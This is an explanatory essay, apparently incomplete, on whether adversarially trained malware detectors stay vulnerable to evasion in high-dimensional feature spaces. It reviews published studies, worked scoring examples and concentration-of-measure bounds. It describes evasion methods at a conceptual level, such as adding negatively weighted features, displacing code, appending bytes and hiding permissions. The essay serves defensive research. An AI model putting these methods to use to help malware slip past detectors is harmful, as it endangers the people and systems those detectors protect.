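# Whether adversarially trained malware detectors remain vulnerable to evasion in high-dimensional feature spaces

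## How a learned malware detector works and what counts as evasion

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data, sending premium-rate text messages at the owner's expense, or locking files for ransom. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that human analysts extract from known samples. Signatures are slow to write, and malware authors can defeat them by encrypting or repackaging an existing program. There is also far more malware than analysts can read. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020.

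Machine learning automates much of the work of detecting malware. Engineers collect programs they already know to be malicious or benign, turn each one into a list of numbers, and fit a function that gives high scores to the malicious ones. The function can then score programs that no analyst has seen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious program until its score drops, while keeping the program working. The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the detector on samples altered in this way. Researchers disagree about how well this protects a detector when the list has thousands of entries, and the answer depends a good deal on how the list is made.

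### One app, from file to verdict

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth et al., 2014) describes a malware detector for Android phones that is simple enough to follow by hand, and researchers still use it as their standard test case. An Android app is a package containing compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares what the app contains and what it needs from the phone. Drebin reads both without running the app, which makes it a static detector (a dynamic one monitors the app as it runs).

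The detector reads an app's manifest for the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. It reads the code for calls to restricted system functions, the permissions those calls actually use, calls common in malware, and all network addresses. Each distinct string is a feature, and Arp and colleagues found about 545,000 of them in a collection of about 129,000 apps. Each app becomes a vector with one entry per feature, set to 1 if the app has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all the entries are 0.

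Training gives each feature $i$ a weight $w_i$, positive if the feature points to malware and negative if it points the other way. (The method is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat surface that separates the two classes with the widest margin.) The score is a plain sum,

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

and Drebin flags the app if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

FakeInstaller is a malware family that hides in copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. On average over the family, the five features that contribute most to Drebin's score are a call to send a text message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84), the telephony hardware (0.57), a second messaging call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). If we assume, for illustration, that an app has these average contributions, that its other features cancel out and that the threshold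 is 2.5, its score is 3.55 and Drebin flags it by a margin of 1.05.

Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign programs, which are the great majority of what a detector sees. Engineers therefore usually choose a tolerable false positive rate, the share of benign programs flagged, and set the threshold to match. Arp and colleagues accepted 1%, at which Drebin caught 94% of the malware. They argued that this meant less than one false alarm per phone, since an American smartphone carried 41 apps on average in 2012. At the same rate, a service that scans a million benign files a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) note in *EMBER2024* that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

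Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier, because the malware that is still detected scores closer to the threshold. If the threshold in the example were 3.4, an attacker would only have to lower the FakeInstaller app's score by 0.15 for it to pass as benign.

### The main representations

Drebin's vector is one choice among several, and the choices differ enormously in size.

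| Representation | What it records | Dimensions | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | strings from manifest and code | 545,000 originally; usually cut to 10,000 | 0 or 1 |
| APIGraph (Android) | Drebin's features, with similar system functions merged | 11,912 | 0 or 1 |
| RAMDA (Android) | selected permissions, system messages and function calls | 379 | 0 or 1 |
| EMBER (Windows) | file statistics, header fields, byte frequencies, strings | 2,381 (version 2); 2,568 (version 3) | counts and other numbers |
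| Raw bytes (Windows) | the file itself | up to about 2 million | 0 to 255 |

Drebin has no fixed size because each new web address in the training apps adds a dimension. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) puts the full Drebin representation at 1.5 million features and keeps the 10,000 most distinctive. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also keeps 10,000 and is the source of the APIGraph figure in the table. RAMDA is a small subset of Drebin's features, and a far larger share of its entries are 1 in a typical app.

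EMBER summarises a Windows program as a fixed-length vector that includes the file's size, its header fields, whether it has a digital signature, and how often each byte value occurs. The detector that classifies these vectors is usually a large collection of decision trees. The original EMBER model's developers reported a detection rate above 92.99% with fewer than 0.1% false positives, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026).

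Raw-byte detectors use no hand-made features. The best known, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, up to a limit that Li and colleagues give as $2^{21}$ bytes, and learns its own features during training.

### Changing the vector and changing the program

A detector scores a program based only on its vector, but an attacker has to deliver an actual program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) supplied the terms that most later work uses for this gap. The problem space is the set of actual programs. The feature space is the set of vectors that the detector can receive, and a feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each program $z$ to its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the detector classify $x + \delta$ as benign. In a problem-space attack, the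 attacker alters the program itself and must accept whatever vector results.

The difference hardly matters for photographs, because an attacker can set any pixel to any value. Every app has a Drebin vector, but apps that differ in ways Drebin does not record share the same one, and many vectors belong to no app at all. For example, one group of Drebin features lists the permissions that an app both requests and uses, so a vector that marks a permission as used but not requested describes an impossible app. Likewise, Android adds the telephony hardware to the manifest whenever an app requests text-message permissions. Changing the telephony entry of the FakeInstaller vector from 1 to 0 lowers its score by 0.57, but no app that still requests permission to send text messages has that vector.

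Even an achievable change usually alters other features too. A new function call needs valid parameters and perhaps other code it depends on, and these set further entries to 1. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra entries side-effect features and write the result as $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the change from these features. The side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally cannot tell which in advance.

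They also proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real programs impose on the vector. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted vector change exactly, which is seldom true of software. Testing a detector on vectors alone therefore tends to overstate the danger, because some of the vectors that evade it match no program the attacker could build. It can also understate the danger if the tester sets the limits too tightly. For example, a test that allows 20 changed features does not cover a single code change that alters 50.

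### What makes an attack realistic

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack that would matter outside the laboratory. The first is that the attacker uses only changes that a tool can actually make to a program. The second is that the changed program behaves as the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers either run tests or use only changes designed to leave behaviour intact.

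The third condition is plausibility. The program should look genuine to an analyst who inspects it, which is hard to check automatically. The fourth is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may clean up a file before scoring it, for instance by deleting code that never runs, and the attack has to still work after this cleanup. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an earlier Android attack on this point because it only added entries to the manifest, and a defender can detect and remove permissions that no code uses. Bostani and colleagues make the same complaint more generally, saying that many evaluations check only that the malware still works.

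Almost all the Android attacks in this literature add features. Adding a feature (0 to 1) means inserting content that the malicious code can ignore, while removing one (1 to 0) may take out something the malware needs. Li and colleagues point out that if an attacker deletes a permission the app uses, the app fails with a runtime error. In the FakeInstaller example, all five heavily weighted features are closely tied to the app's purpose of sending messages, so they are awkward to remove. An attacker who leaves them in place needs to add features with negative weights. If each had a weight of −0.3, adding three would lower the score to 2.65, still above the threshold of 2.5, and adding a fourth would lower it to 2.35.

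Adding features to an app is usually easier than removing them, but there are exceptions in both directions. Arp and colleagues concede that static analysis cannot rule out code that is obfuscated or that the app downloads later, so an attacker can sometimes hide a feature while keeping the behaviour. Additions have side effects, and a bloated or oddly assembled app may attract suspicion. Still, the difference is large enough that one family of defences, monotone detectors, relies on it entirely. Adding a feature can never lower the malware score these detectors assign.

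The capability set is the set of changes an attacker can make. McFadden and colleagues use pieces of code from benign apps, each with a known effect on the feature vector. Of these pieces, 3,143 change at least one of the 10,000 features in the Drebin vector, and 1,739 change at least one of the 379 in RAMDA's. An attacker with such a set can move through the feature space only in fixed steps and cannot reach most points in it.

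### Attackers, budgets and scores

A threat model states what the attacker knows, what it may change and what resources it may use. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its features, its weights and the exact score of any input. A black-box attacker can only submit programs and see the output. Some studies include a confidence score in that output, which is generous to the attacker. McFadden and colleagues show the attacker only the verdict, benign or malicious, and allow 20 submissions per sample. Their attacker prepares on a surrogate, a stand-in detector trained on different data.

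Researchers study white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the detector, even though real attackers rarely know so much. Pierazzi and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. McFadden and colleagues add the practical reason that if a black-box attack fails, nobody can tell whether the detector was robust or the attacker lacked information. Bostani and colleagues list the belief that full knowledge guarantees the strongest attack among the common mistakes in this field. A well-informed attacker with a poor search method can do worse than an uninformed attacker with a good one.

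The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change. For 0/1 vectors, it is normally the maximum number of features that can differ between the original vector and the altered one (their Hamming distance). The attack above that needed four added features fails under a budget of three. Feature counts are easy to compute but are a poor measure of the attacker's real effort. Pierazzi and colleagues tested Drebin and a hardened version of it against an attack that only adds code from benign apps. The hardened version has more even weights, which force an attacker to change more features. Excluding apps on which their tools crashed, every malicious app that either detector had caught evaded it after the attack. The code changes took less than 100 seconds for most apps.

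Such experiments are summarised by attack success rate and robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware that the attack gets past the detector. It excludes samples that the detector had already missed, because counting them would inflate the rate. Robust accuracy is the share of malware that the detector still catches after the attack.

Suppose a detector catches 940 of 1,000 malicious apps. An attack with a budget of five features gets 188 of those 940 past the detector, a success rate of 20%. The detector still catches 752, so its robust accuracy is 75.2% of all the malware, or 80% if the experimenter starts only with detected samples, as Bostani and colleagues do. If the budget rises to 20 features and 564 apps evade detection, the success rate is 60% and robust accuracy falls to 37.6%, or 40% of the initially detected samples. The detector is the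 same in both cases, so a robust accuracy figure means very little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

Measured evasion rates also depend on which apps count as malware. McFadden and colleagues tested a black-box attack on seven types of Android detector and three feature spaces, counting an app as malware if at least two antivirus scanners had flagged it. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. When they required four scanners, it succeeded 94.1% of the time. They attribute the rise partly to the attacker's surrogate models, which approximated the target detector better when the labels were cleaner.

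Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first. They then tested how well their own EMBER-based detector ranked malicious files above benign ones. On ordinary test files, it misranked about 3 in every 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one benign file. On the files the antivirus products had initially missed, it misranked about 46 in every 1,000, even though nobody had altered those files to evade this particular detector.

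Robust accuracy measured with one attack can also overstate a detector's worst-case accuracy, but not understate it, because a better attack under the same budget may find evasions that the first one missed. A detector that resists every attack in a study may still be evaded by one that the study did not include.

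## How adversarial training hardens a malware detector

Adversarial training alters malware to evade the current detector, then trains the detector on the altered samples. It repeats this for thousands of rounds, attacking the updated detector each time.

### The objective

Training needs a measure of error, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. Here $x$ is a program's feature vector, $y$ is its correct label (1 for malware, 0 for benign) and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the detector, such as Drebin's weights. The loss is close to zero when the detector is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, took a stricter objective from image recognition and adapted it to malware:

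$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\bar{x},y)\right].$$

In this formula, $S(x)$ is the set of vectors that the attacker may turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. The maximum is the loss on $\bar{x}$, the member of $S(x)$ on which the detector does worst. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over $D$, the distribution of programs and their labels, and the outer minimum selects the $\theta$ that makes this average as small as possible. For a benign program, $S(x)$ contains only $x$, because honest developers do not want their software to look like malware.

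The set $S(x)$ encodes the threat model. Al-Dujaili and colleagues described each Windows program by which of 22,761 system functions it calls, and they let the attacker add any number of calls but remove none. If a program makes 100 of these calls, the attacker can add or leave out each of the other 22,661, so $S(x)$ has $2^{22{,}661}$ members, a number with more than 6,800 digits. That is too many to check, so the procedure has to search for one that evades the detector.

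### One training round

Each round of Al-Dujaili and colleagues' procedure starts with a batch of 16 programs, some malicious and some benign. For each malicious vector, the search computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each entry increased slightly. The entries must end up as 0 or 1, but gradient methods need to move gradually, so the search temporarily allows fractions. It takes 50 steps of 0.02, just enough to move an entry from 0 to 1. Each step moves every entry in whichever direction raises the loss, keeping all entries between 0 and 1. This is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search in work on images.

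The search then rounds the result to a valid binary vector. One version uses the same cutoff for every entry, and another draws a random cutoff for each. Any entry that was 1 in the original goes back to 1, so the malware keeps all its original features. If the rounded vector has a higher loss than the original, it replaces the original in the batch and keeps the label "malware". Finally, the procedure adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss on the whole batch. The next search runs against the adjusted detector.

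In the FakeInstaller example, the app scored 3.55 against a threshold of 2.5, and adding four features with weights of −0.3 each lowered its score to 2.35. Under a common loss function, which for malware is $L=\ln(1+e^{-(f(x)-t)})$, this alteration raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.77. With a step size of 0.1, a training update on the altered app then increases the weight of every feature present in it by about 0.054. Counting only the five original features and the four added ones, the altered app now scores 2.83, and the detector flags it again.

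The protection is partly general, because the five messaging features now weigh more in every app that has them. But an attacker who adds features other than those four, still weighted at −0.3, can get the app past the detector with five additions, one more than before. Benign apps also contain the four features, and when such apps appear in later batches, training on them lowers the weights again. If the weights don't fall far enough, the detector starts flagging benign software.

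Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating the altered vector as an ordinary training sample. If that vector truly maximises the loss, a small change of $\theta$ that lowers the loss on it also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and that the search finds the true maximum. Neither assumption holds for typical neural networks. The method is used anyway because it has worked in experiments on images.

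### Early experiments

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tried a simpler procedure on neural networks that took all 545,333 Drebin features as input. Their search used a version of the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which adds the one feature whose gradient points most strongly towards "benign", recomputes the gradient and repeats. They allowed at most 20 additions, all in the manifest. In the published version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), the attack misled the detector on 63% of the malware.

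As a defence, Grosse and colleagues generated one set of adversarial examples, briefly trained the network on them and attacked it again. For one network, training on 100 examples cut the attack success rate from 73% to 67%, but with 250 examples the rate rose as high as 79%. They noted that they had done only one iteration and that ideally one would keep generating new examples against each retrained network. The min-max procedure generates new examples against the current network at every training step.

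Al-Dujaili and colleagues adversarially trained detectors with four searches, then ran every search against every detector. The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection for three of those searches and for the Grosse search. That share includes unaltered malware that the detector missed, which is why the first column of figures matters.

| Search used in training | Unaltered malware | PGD, fixed cutoff | PGD, random cutoffs | One feature at a time | Grosse search |
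|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| PGD, fixed cutoff | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| PGD, random cutoffs | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| One feature at a time | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 7.9% | 98.6% |

Every adversarially trained detector in the table does well against the search used to train it. For the detector trained with random cutoffs, that search raises the evasion rate only 0.2 percentage points above the rate for unmodified malware. Results against other searches vary widely. Training on one added feature at a time gives almost no protection against PGD, probably because 50 single additions explore far less of the feature space than a search that can switch on thousands of features at once. Training with random cutoffs produces by far the best detector, but it still misses 35.0% of the malware under the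 Grosse search.

These detectors also raise far too many false alarms for practical use. Ordinary training gave a false positive rate of 8.2%, and training with random cutoffs raised it to 11.8%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that the altered malware came to resemble benign programs, so detectors that learned to flag it also flagged some benign programs. The experiment took place entirely in feature space, with no limit on how many features could be added, so some of the vectors may describe programs that no attacker would build.

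Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in a study at the security company McAfee titled *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, reported a more favorable result. They tested a proprietary neural network that used 491 features computed from logs of the system functions a program calls. They used JSMA to create adversarial examples against a substitute network, then tried them on the proprietary detector. Adding just two features cut its detection rate to 14.7%. After they added such examples to the training data, detection of adversarial examples rose from 30.4% to 93.1%. Detection of ordinary malware barely changed (88.3% to 88.8%), and the share of clean files classified correctly rose from 96.4% to at least 99.5%.

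The test examples appear to come from the same attack as the training examples, and Huang and colleagues do not report a new attack on the retrained detector. So 0.931 measures how well the detector recognises the old attack, and an attacker who knows about the retraining could evade the detector more often. Huang and colleagues call defence against a strong adaptive attack an open challenge.

Both groups also tried to limit the attacker by reducing the number of features. Huang and colleagues compressed their 491 features to 19 dimensions, which raised detection of adversarial examples to 0.913 but cut the share of clean files classified correctly to 0.674. When Grosse and colleagues kept only the 233,727 manifest features, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time, compared with about 62% on the full set. They attribute the increase to each remaining feature having more influence on the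 classification, which makes each of the attacker's changes more effective.

### Training on working Windows programs

All these experiments trained detectors on altered vectors. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) instead trained MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes, on altered programs meant to run as before. They used three attacks, all of which use the detector's gradient to choose changes that lower the malware score. The displacement attack moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, the rewriting attack replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the appending attack adds bytes to the end of the file.

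The rewriting attack was initially too slow for adversarial training, averaging 4,424 seconds per program in earlier work. One epoch (a full pass through the training data) needed 55,000 batches with four adversarial examples each, which would have taken about 31 years at that speed. Lucas and colleagues stopped the attack after one to ten passes through each file, instead of the 200 allowed in earlier work. They also sped up the code and ran more than 140 parallel processes across thirteen servers. An epoch then took between one and ten days.

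Half of each batch of eight files was adversarial and half was ordinary. This mix corresponds to a weighted version of the objective,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \left[\lambda \max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\bar{x},y) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x,y)\right],$$

with the weight $\lambda$ at its usual value of 0.5. A higher $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on altered programs and less on the unaltered ones that make up most of a detector's work.

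For the test, Lucas and colleagues attacked the trained detectors with full knowledge of their weights, using 100 malicious programs that had played no part in training. They allowed up to 200 passes per program and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the best configurations, training on an attack cut its success rate as follows:

- displacement, from 90% to 5%
- rewriting, from 26% to 6%
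- appending, from 84% to 30%

This is much stronger evidence than the McAfee result, because the attacks ran from scratch against each hardened detector and had at least twenty times as many passes as the rewriting and displacement attacks used in training. But the sample is small, and these are the best results from many configurations.

Adversarial training works much better when it searches for harmful changes than when it applies random ones. When Lucas and colleagues applied displacement changes at random during training, the attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 78%, compared with 13% when the gradient guided the changes. The search doesn't have to be exhaustive, since training with a single guided pass lowered the rate to 30%, three passes to 16% and ten to 9%.

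Training on attacks that make larger changes to a file can weaken a detector. Detectors trained on attacks that added 1% to a file's size resisted attacks that added 5% about as well as detectors trained on the larger additions. When a detector was trained on appending attacks that added up to 5%, the share of ordinary malware it caught at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 96% to 17%. It also became easier to evade, because keeping false positives at 0.1% now required a threshold that most malware didn't reach.

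Even good configurations reduce detection on unaltered files somewhat, particularly early in training. With displacement training, it fell from 96.1% to 89.8% after 10,000 batches, then recovered to 94.8% by the end of the epoch. The detector gained most of its robustness in those first 10,000 batches, so the rest of the training mainly restored accuracy on unaltered files.

Training against one attack gave uneven protection against the others. Displacement training lowered the success of the rewriting attack from 26% to 15% and that of the appending attack from 84% to 65%. Rewriting training did little against the other two, cutting the success of displacement from 90% to 76% at best. Training on all three together left success rates of 14% for displacement, 13% for rewriting and 21% for appending, while ordinary detection fell to 91.2%. Lucas and colleagues then tested this combined detector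 against changes it had not trained on, such as renaming or adding file sections. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector.

### Whether altered vectors can stand in for altered programs

Working on vectors is far cheaper, and Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, argue that it is also enough. They build on Pierazzi and colleagues' result that every problem-space attack has a feature-space counterpart. Let $R(z)$ be the set of working programs that an attacker can make from a malicious program $z$. If the vector $\varphi(z')$ of every such program $z'$ lies inside $S(x)$, the set that the defender trains on, then the worst real program cannot be worse than the worst vector:

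$$\max_{z'\in R(z)} L(\theta,\varphi(z'),1)\;\le\;\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\bar{x},1).$$

On this argument, a detector that is robust in feature space is also robust to real programs, so the defender never has to build any such programs. The inequality is correct, but it guarantees protection only if real changes fall inside $S(x)$ and the detector is robust on all of $S(x)$.

Doan and colleagues trained detectors on EMBER-style feature vectors from 20 million samples, then tested them on altered files rather than altered feature vectors. On 7,137 malicious files padded with constant bytes, an ordinary neural network detected 69.5% and an adversarially trained one detected 92.6%. On 1,001 files from a stronger attack, they detected 74.9% and 91.8%, respectively. A Bayesian version, which averages the predictions of several differently trained networks, detected 99.9% of both sets.

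These tests are easier than they look because neither set of files came from an attack on the hardened networks. The padding is also a weak attack on this representation, since a decision-tree detector with no adversarial training caught 92.5% of the padded files, almost the same share as the hardened network did.

In Doan and colleagues' own feature-space results, the second premise holds only for small attack budgets. The budget is the largest change allowed in any single feature. Their best detector's accuracy on the 20-million-sample collection was 95.5% with no attack and 94.2% at a budget of 0.03, but 62.9% at 0.1 and 23.1% at 0.3. The argument therefore covers real attacks only if their vectors stay within a small distance of the original. Doan and colleagues assume that the constraints on real programs are at least as strict as those on vectors, which is plausible if $S(x)$ contains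 every vector a real program could have. The assumption needs checking when the budget is small, because an attacker who appends a large block of content can change a file's size and byte frequencies a great deal.

An earlier paper, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022), compared the two kinds of training directly. It retrained Android detectors on either altered vectors or actual altered apps, then attacked both with altered apps. Two attacks that reorganised an app's code reduced the detection rate to 0% for MaMaDroid, a detector that summarises an app by how often functions in one family of code call functions in another. The rate stayed at 0% after retraining on altered vectors, but rose to 77% for one attack and 96% for the other after retraining on altered apps.

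The difference was smaller for Drebin. Against an attack that hid an app's permission requests from the detector, the original caught 42%, versions retrained on feature vectors caught 53% and 55%, and a version retrained on altered apps caught 88%. One kind of retraining on feature vectors lowered detection of the same attack from 61% to 50% in a neural network that used Drebin's features.

The comparison favours retraining on apps because those detectors were tested on the same attack they had trained on, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When Berger and colleagues retrained Drebin on a different app-altering attack, which hid suspicious function calls, detection of the permission attack still rose by 33 percentage points. Retraining on an attack that encrypted text in the code raised it by only 9 points.

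These results are consistent with the inequality. An altered app that evades the detector has a vector that the detector calls benign, so the retrained detectors still had adversarial examples in feature space. The second premise fails because they were not robust on all of $S(x)$. The adversarial vectors used in retraining came from two simple searches, one that changes random entries and one that changes one entry at a time while penalising distance from the original. The attacks on MaMaDroid shift many linked entries together, which neither search is likely to do. A defender could make the second premise hold by shrinking $S(x)$ to the kinds of vectors those searches reach, but then the first premise would fail because the real changes would lie outside $S(x)$.

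If the attacker can hide features, the first premise is false for $S(x)$, the additions-only set that Al-Dujaili and colleagues used. Hiding a permission request changes a 1 to a 0, and no vector in $S(x)$ includes that change.

A stronger feature-space search might have narrowed the differences that Berger and colleagues found, as they did not test PGD. Some evidence also suggests that unrealistic samples help. Lucas and colleagues trained one detector on files whose most influential bytes they had overwritten, whether or not the program still ran. This cut the success of the displacement attack by 26%, the rewriting attack by 16% and the appending attack by 36%. Training on working examples of each attack did much better against that attack. Training on the broken files also reduced ordinary detection more, from 96% to 86%.

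### What a low training loss guarantees

The objective contains a true maximum, but the search returns some vector $\hat{x}$ that may fall well short of it:

$$L(\theta,\hat{x},1)\;\le\;\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)}L(\theta,\bar{x},1).$$

Adversarial training lowers the detector's loss on the program variants that the attack search finds. The worst-case loss over all allowed variants often falls too, because the same weights score every program. This is why Lucas and colleagues' detectors resisted longer and larger attacks than those they had trained on. But training does not limit the gap between the two losses. A poor search even makes training look more successful, because the measured loss is low from the start.

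Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried to measure how much of $S(x)$ their searches covered by counting the distinct malware vectors used to train each detector. PGD with random cutoffs produced about four times as many as ordinary training, while the one-feature-at-a-time search produced hardly any more. The count broadly matched the detectors' resistance to other searches, so it is a useful warning sign, but the vectors counted are a tiny fraction of those an attacker could try. The training set held roughly 11,400 malicious programs, so even PGD with random cutoffs produced only some 46,000 vectors, whereas an attacker starting from a single program with 100 calls can choose from $2^{22{,}661}$. Adversarial training achieves a low loss on the changes its search found, and usually on similar ones. To rule out evasion by other changes, a defender would need an upper bound on the maximum loss over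 $S(x)$, which the procedure never computes.

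## Why high dimension is said to favour the attacker

The altered programs that adversarial training leaves out matter only if some of them evade the detector. According to a well-known argument, some of these programs nearly always will if the detector has thousands of features, however well it was trained. The argument has a simple version based on summing the detector's weights and a more general one based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is over whether real programs meet its assumptions and whether it correctly measures the attacker's effort.

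### Many small weights add up

A linear detector like Drebin sums the weights of the features an app has and flags the app only if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a malicious app scores 3 points above the threshold, and its author can freely add 1% of all the detector's features, each with a weight of −0.1. If the detector has 500 features, the author can add 5 of them and lower the score by 0.5, which isn't enough. If it has 10,000, the author has 100 to choose from, and adding any 30 lowers the score to the threshold, so the app passes.

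If adversarial training shrinks those weights to −0.02, all 100 additions lower the score by only 2 points, and the attack fails. But if the engineers then extend the detector to 100,000 features and the weights stay at −0.02, the attacker can choose from 1,000 features, and adding 150 of them lowers the score by 3 points, which is enough to evade detection.

An attacker who can add a share $p$ of $n$ features, each with weight $-w$, can lower the score by at most $pnw$. Overcoming a margin of $m$ takes $m/w$ additions. The number of features therefore determines whether the attack is possible, but not how many additions it takes. Evading the hardened detector with 100,000 features takes five times as many additions as evading the unhardened one with 10,000, and both attacks fail if the attacker can add only 20 features.

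The example also assumes that the weights stay the same size as features are added, but training may shrink them. Suppose the engineers add an exact copy of every feature. Training can split each weight equally between the original and the copy, which leaves every app's score unchanged. The attacker then has twice as many features to add, but each changes the score half as much. Extra features help the attacker only if they offer new ways to lower the score and training doesn't shrink the weights enough to compensate.

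The share of features the attacker can change also matters. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let a PGD attack change only a random subset of an image's pixel values. Against a network trained on a large collection of photographs, the attack became much less effective only when the subset fell below about 10% of the values. When the size of each change was limited, success depended on that limit multiplied by the share of values the attacker could change, as a simple linear model predicts. An attacker who controls 1% of the values therefore needs changes 100 times as large as one who controls them all. A malware author facing 0/1 features can't make up for controlling fewer features with larger changes, because no feature can change by more than 1.

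Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculated how vulnerable linear classifiers are to changes that leave the true label intact. They found that even for these classifiers, the effect of giving a model more parameters relative to its data depends on the metric and the regime, so theory doesn't support a general rule that larger models are more vulnerable.

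### Why almost every vector lies near an error

The geometric version of the argument needs no assumption about the detector's weights. It relies on concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that nearly all points lie close to any region that isn't too small.

Coin tosses illustrate why high dimension is said to favour the attacker. The result of tossing 10,000 fair coins can be written as a vector of 0s and 1s. The number of heads will be close to 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 50. Suppose a detector gets a vector wrong exactly when it has 4,884 heads or fewer, which is true of about 1% of vectors. About 99% of vectors have at most 5,116 heads, so an attacker can move almost any vector into the error region by turning over at most 232 coins, or 2.3% of them, from heads to tails.

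A differently shaped error region would not protect the detector any better. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, applied a classical theorem about binary vectors, which states that regions like the one in the example have the fewest close neighbours for their size. They calculated that an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 99% by changing about $2.34\sqrt{n}$ entries, or 234 when $n$ is 10,000.

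This result assumes that every vector is equally likely. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to many other distributions, including those whose features are independent but not equally common. A bound for this case follows in two steps from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability.

Let $E$ be the set of vectors that the detector gets wrong, and let $\varepsilon$ be its probability. Let $D(x)$ be the Hamming distance from $x$ to the nearest member of $E$, so that $D(x)=0$ inside $E$. Changing one feature of $x$ changes $D(x)$ by at most 1. If the features are independent and $a$ is the average value of $D$, McDiarmid's inequality gives

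$$\Pr[D\le a-b]\le e^{-2b^2/n}\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[D\ge a+b]\le e^{-2b^2/n}$$

for any positive $b$.

When $b=a$, the left-hand inequality bounds the probability that $D\le 0$. This event means that $x$ lies in $E$, which has probability $\varepsilon$. Hence $\varepsilon\le e^{-2a^2/n}$, so $a\le\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. On average, a vector is therefore close to an error.

Next, choose a small share $\delta$ of vectors to leave out, and set $b=\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ in the right-hand inequality. Its right side becomes $\delta$, so at most a share $\delta$ of vectors lie further than $a+b$ from an error. All the others satisfy

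$$D(x)\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, the bound gives these distances:

| Features | Changes that suffice for 99% of vectors | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 303 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.3% |

These are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and a particular detector may misclassify points much closer to the original input. For independent features in general, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) describes the growth with $\sqrt n$ as optimal up to a constant. It also gives an algorithm that finds such nearby points quickly.

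Making the detector more accurate helps little, because the error rate enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to 0.0001%, raises the distance for 10,000 features only from 303 changes to 415.

The result is less useful to a malware author than it looks, because the errors include false alarms on benign programs as well as missed malware. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem holds for any unwanted region, so $E$ can instead contain only malware that the detector misses. But the nearest member of $E$ may then represent a different malicious program. An attacker who wants to lock files for ransom gains nothing by reaching an undetected program that displays advertisements. The bound also assumes the attacker can change any feature in either direction, whereas real attackers mostly add features and can add only some of them.

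### Whether the attacker pays for the count or the share

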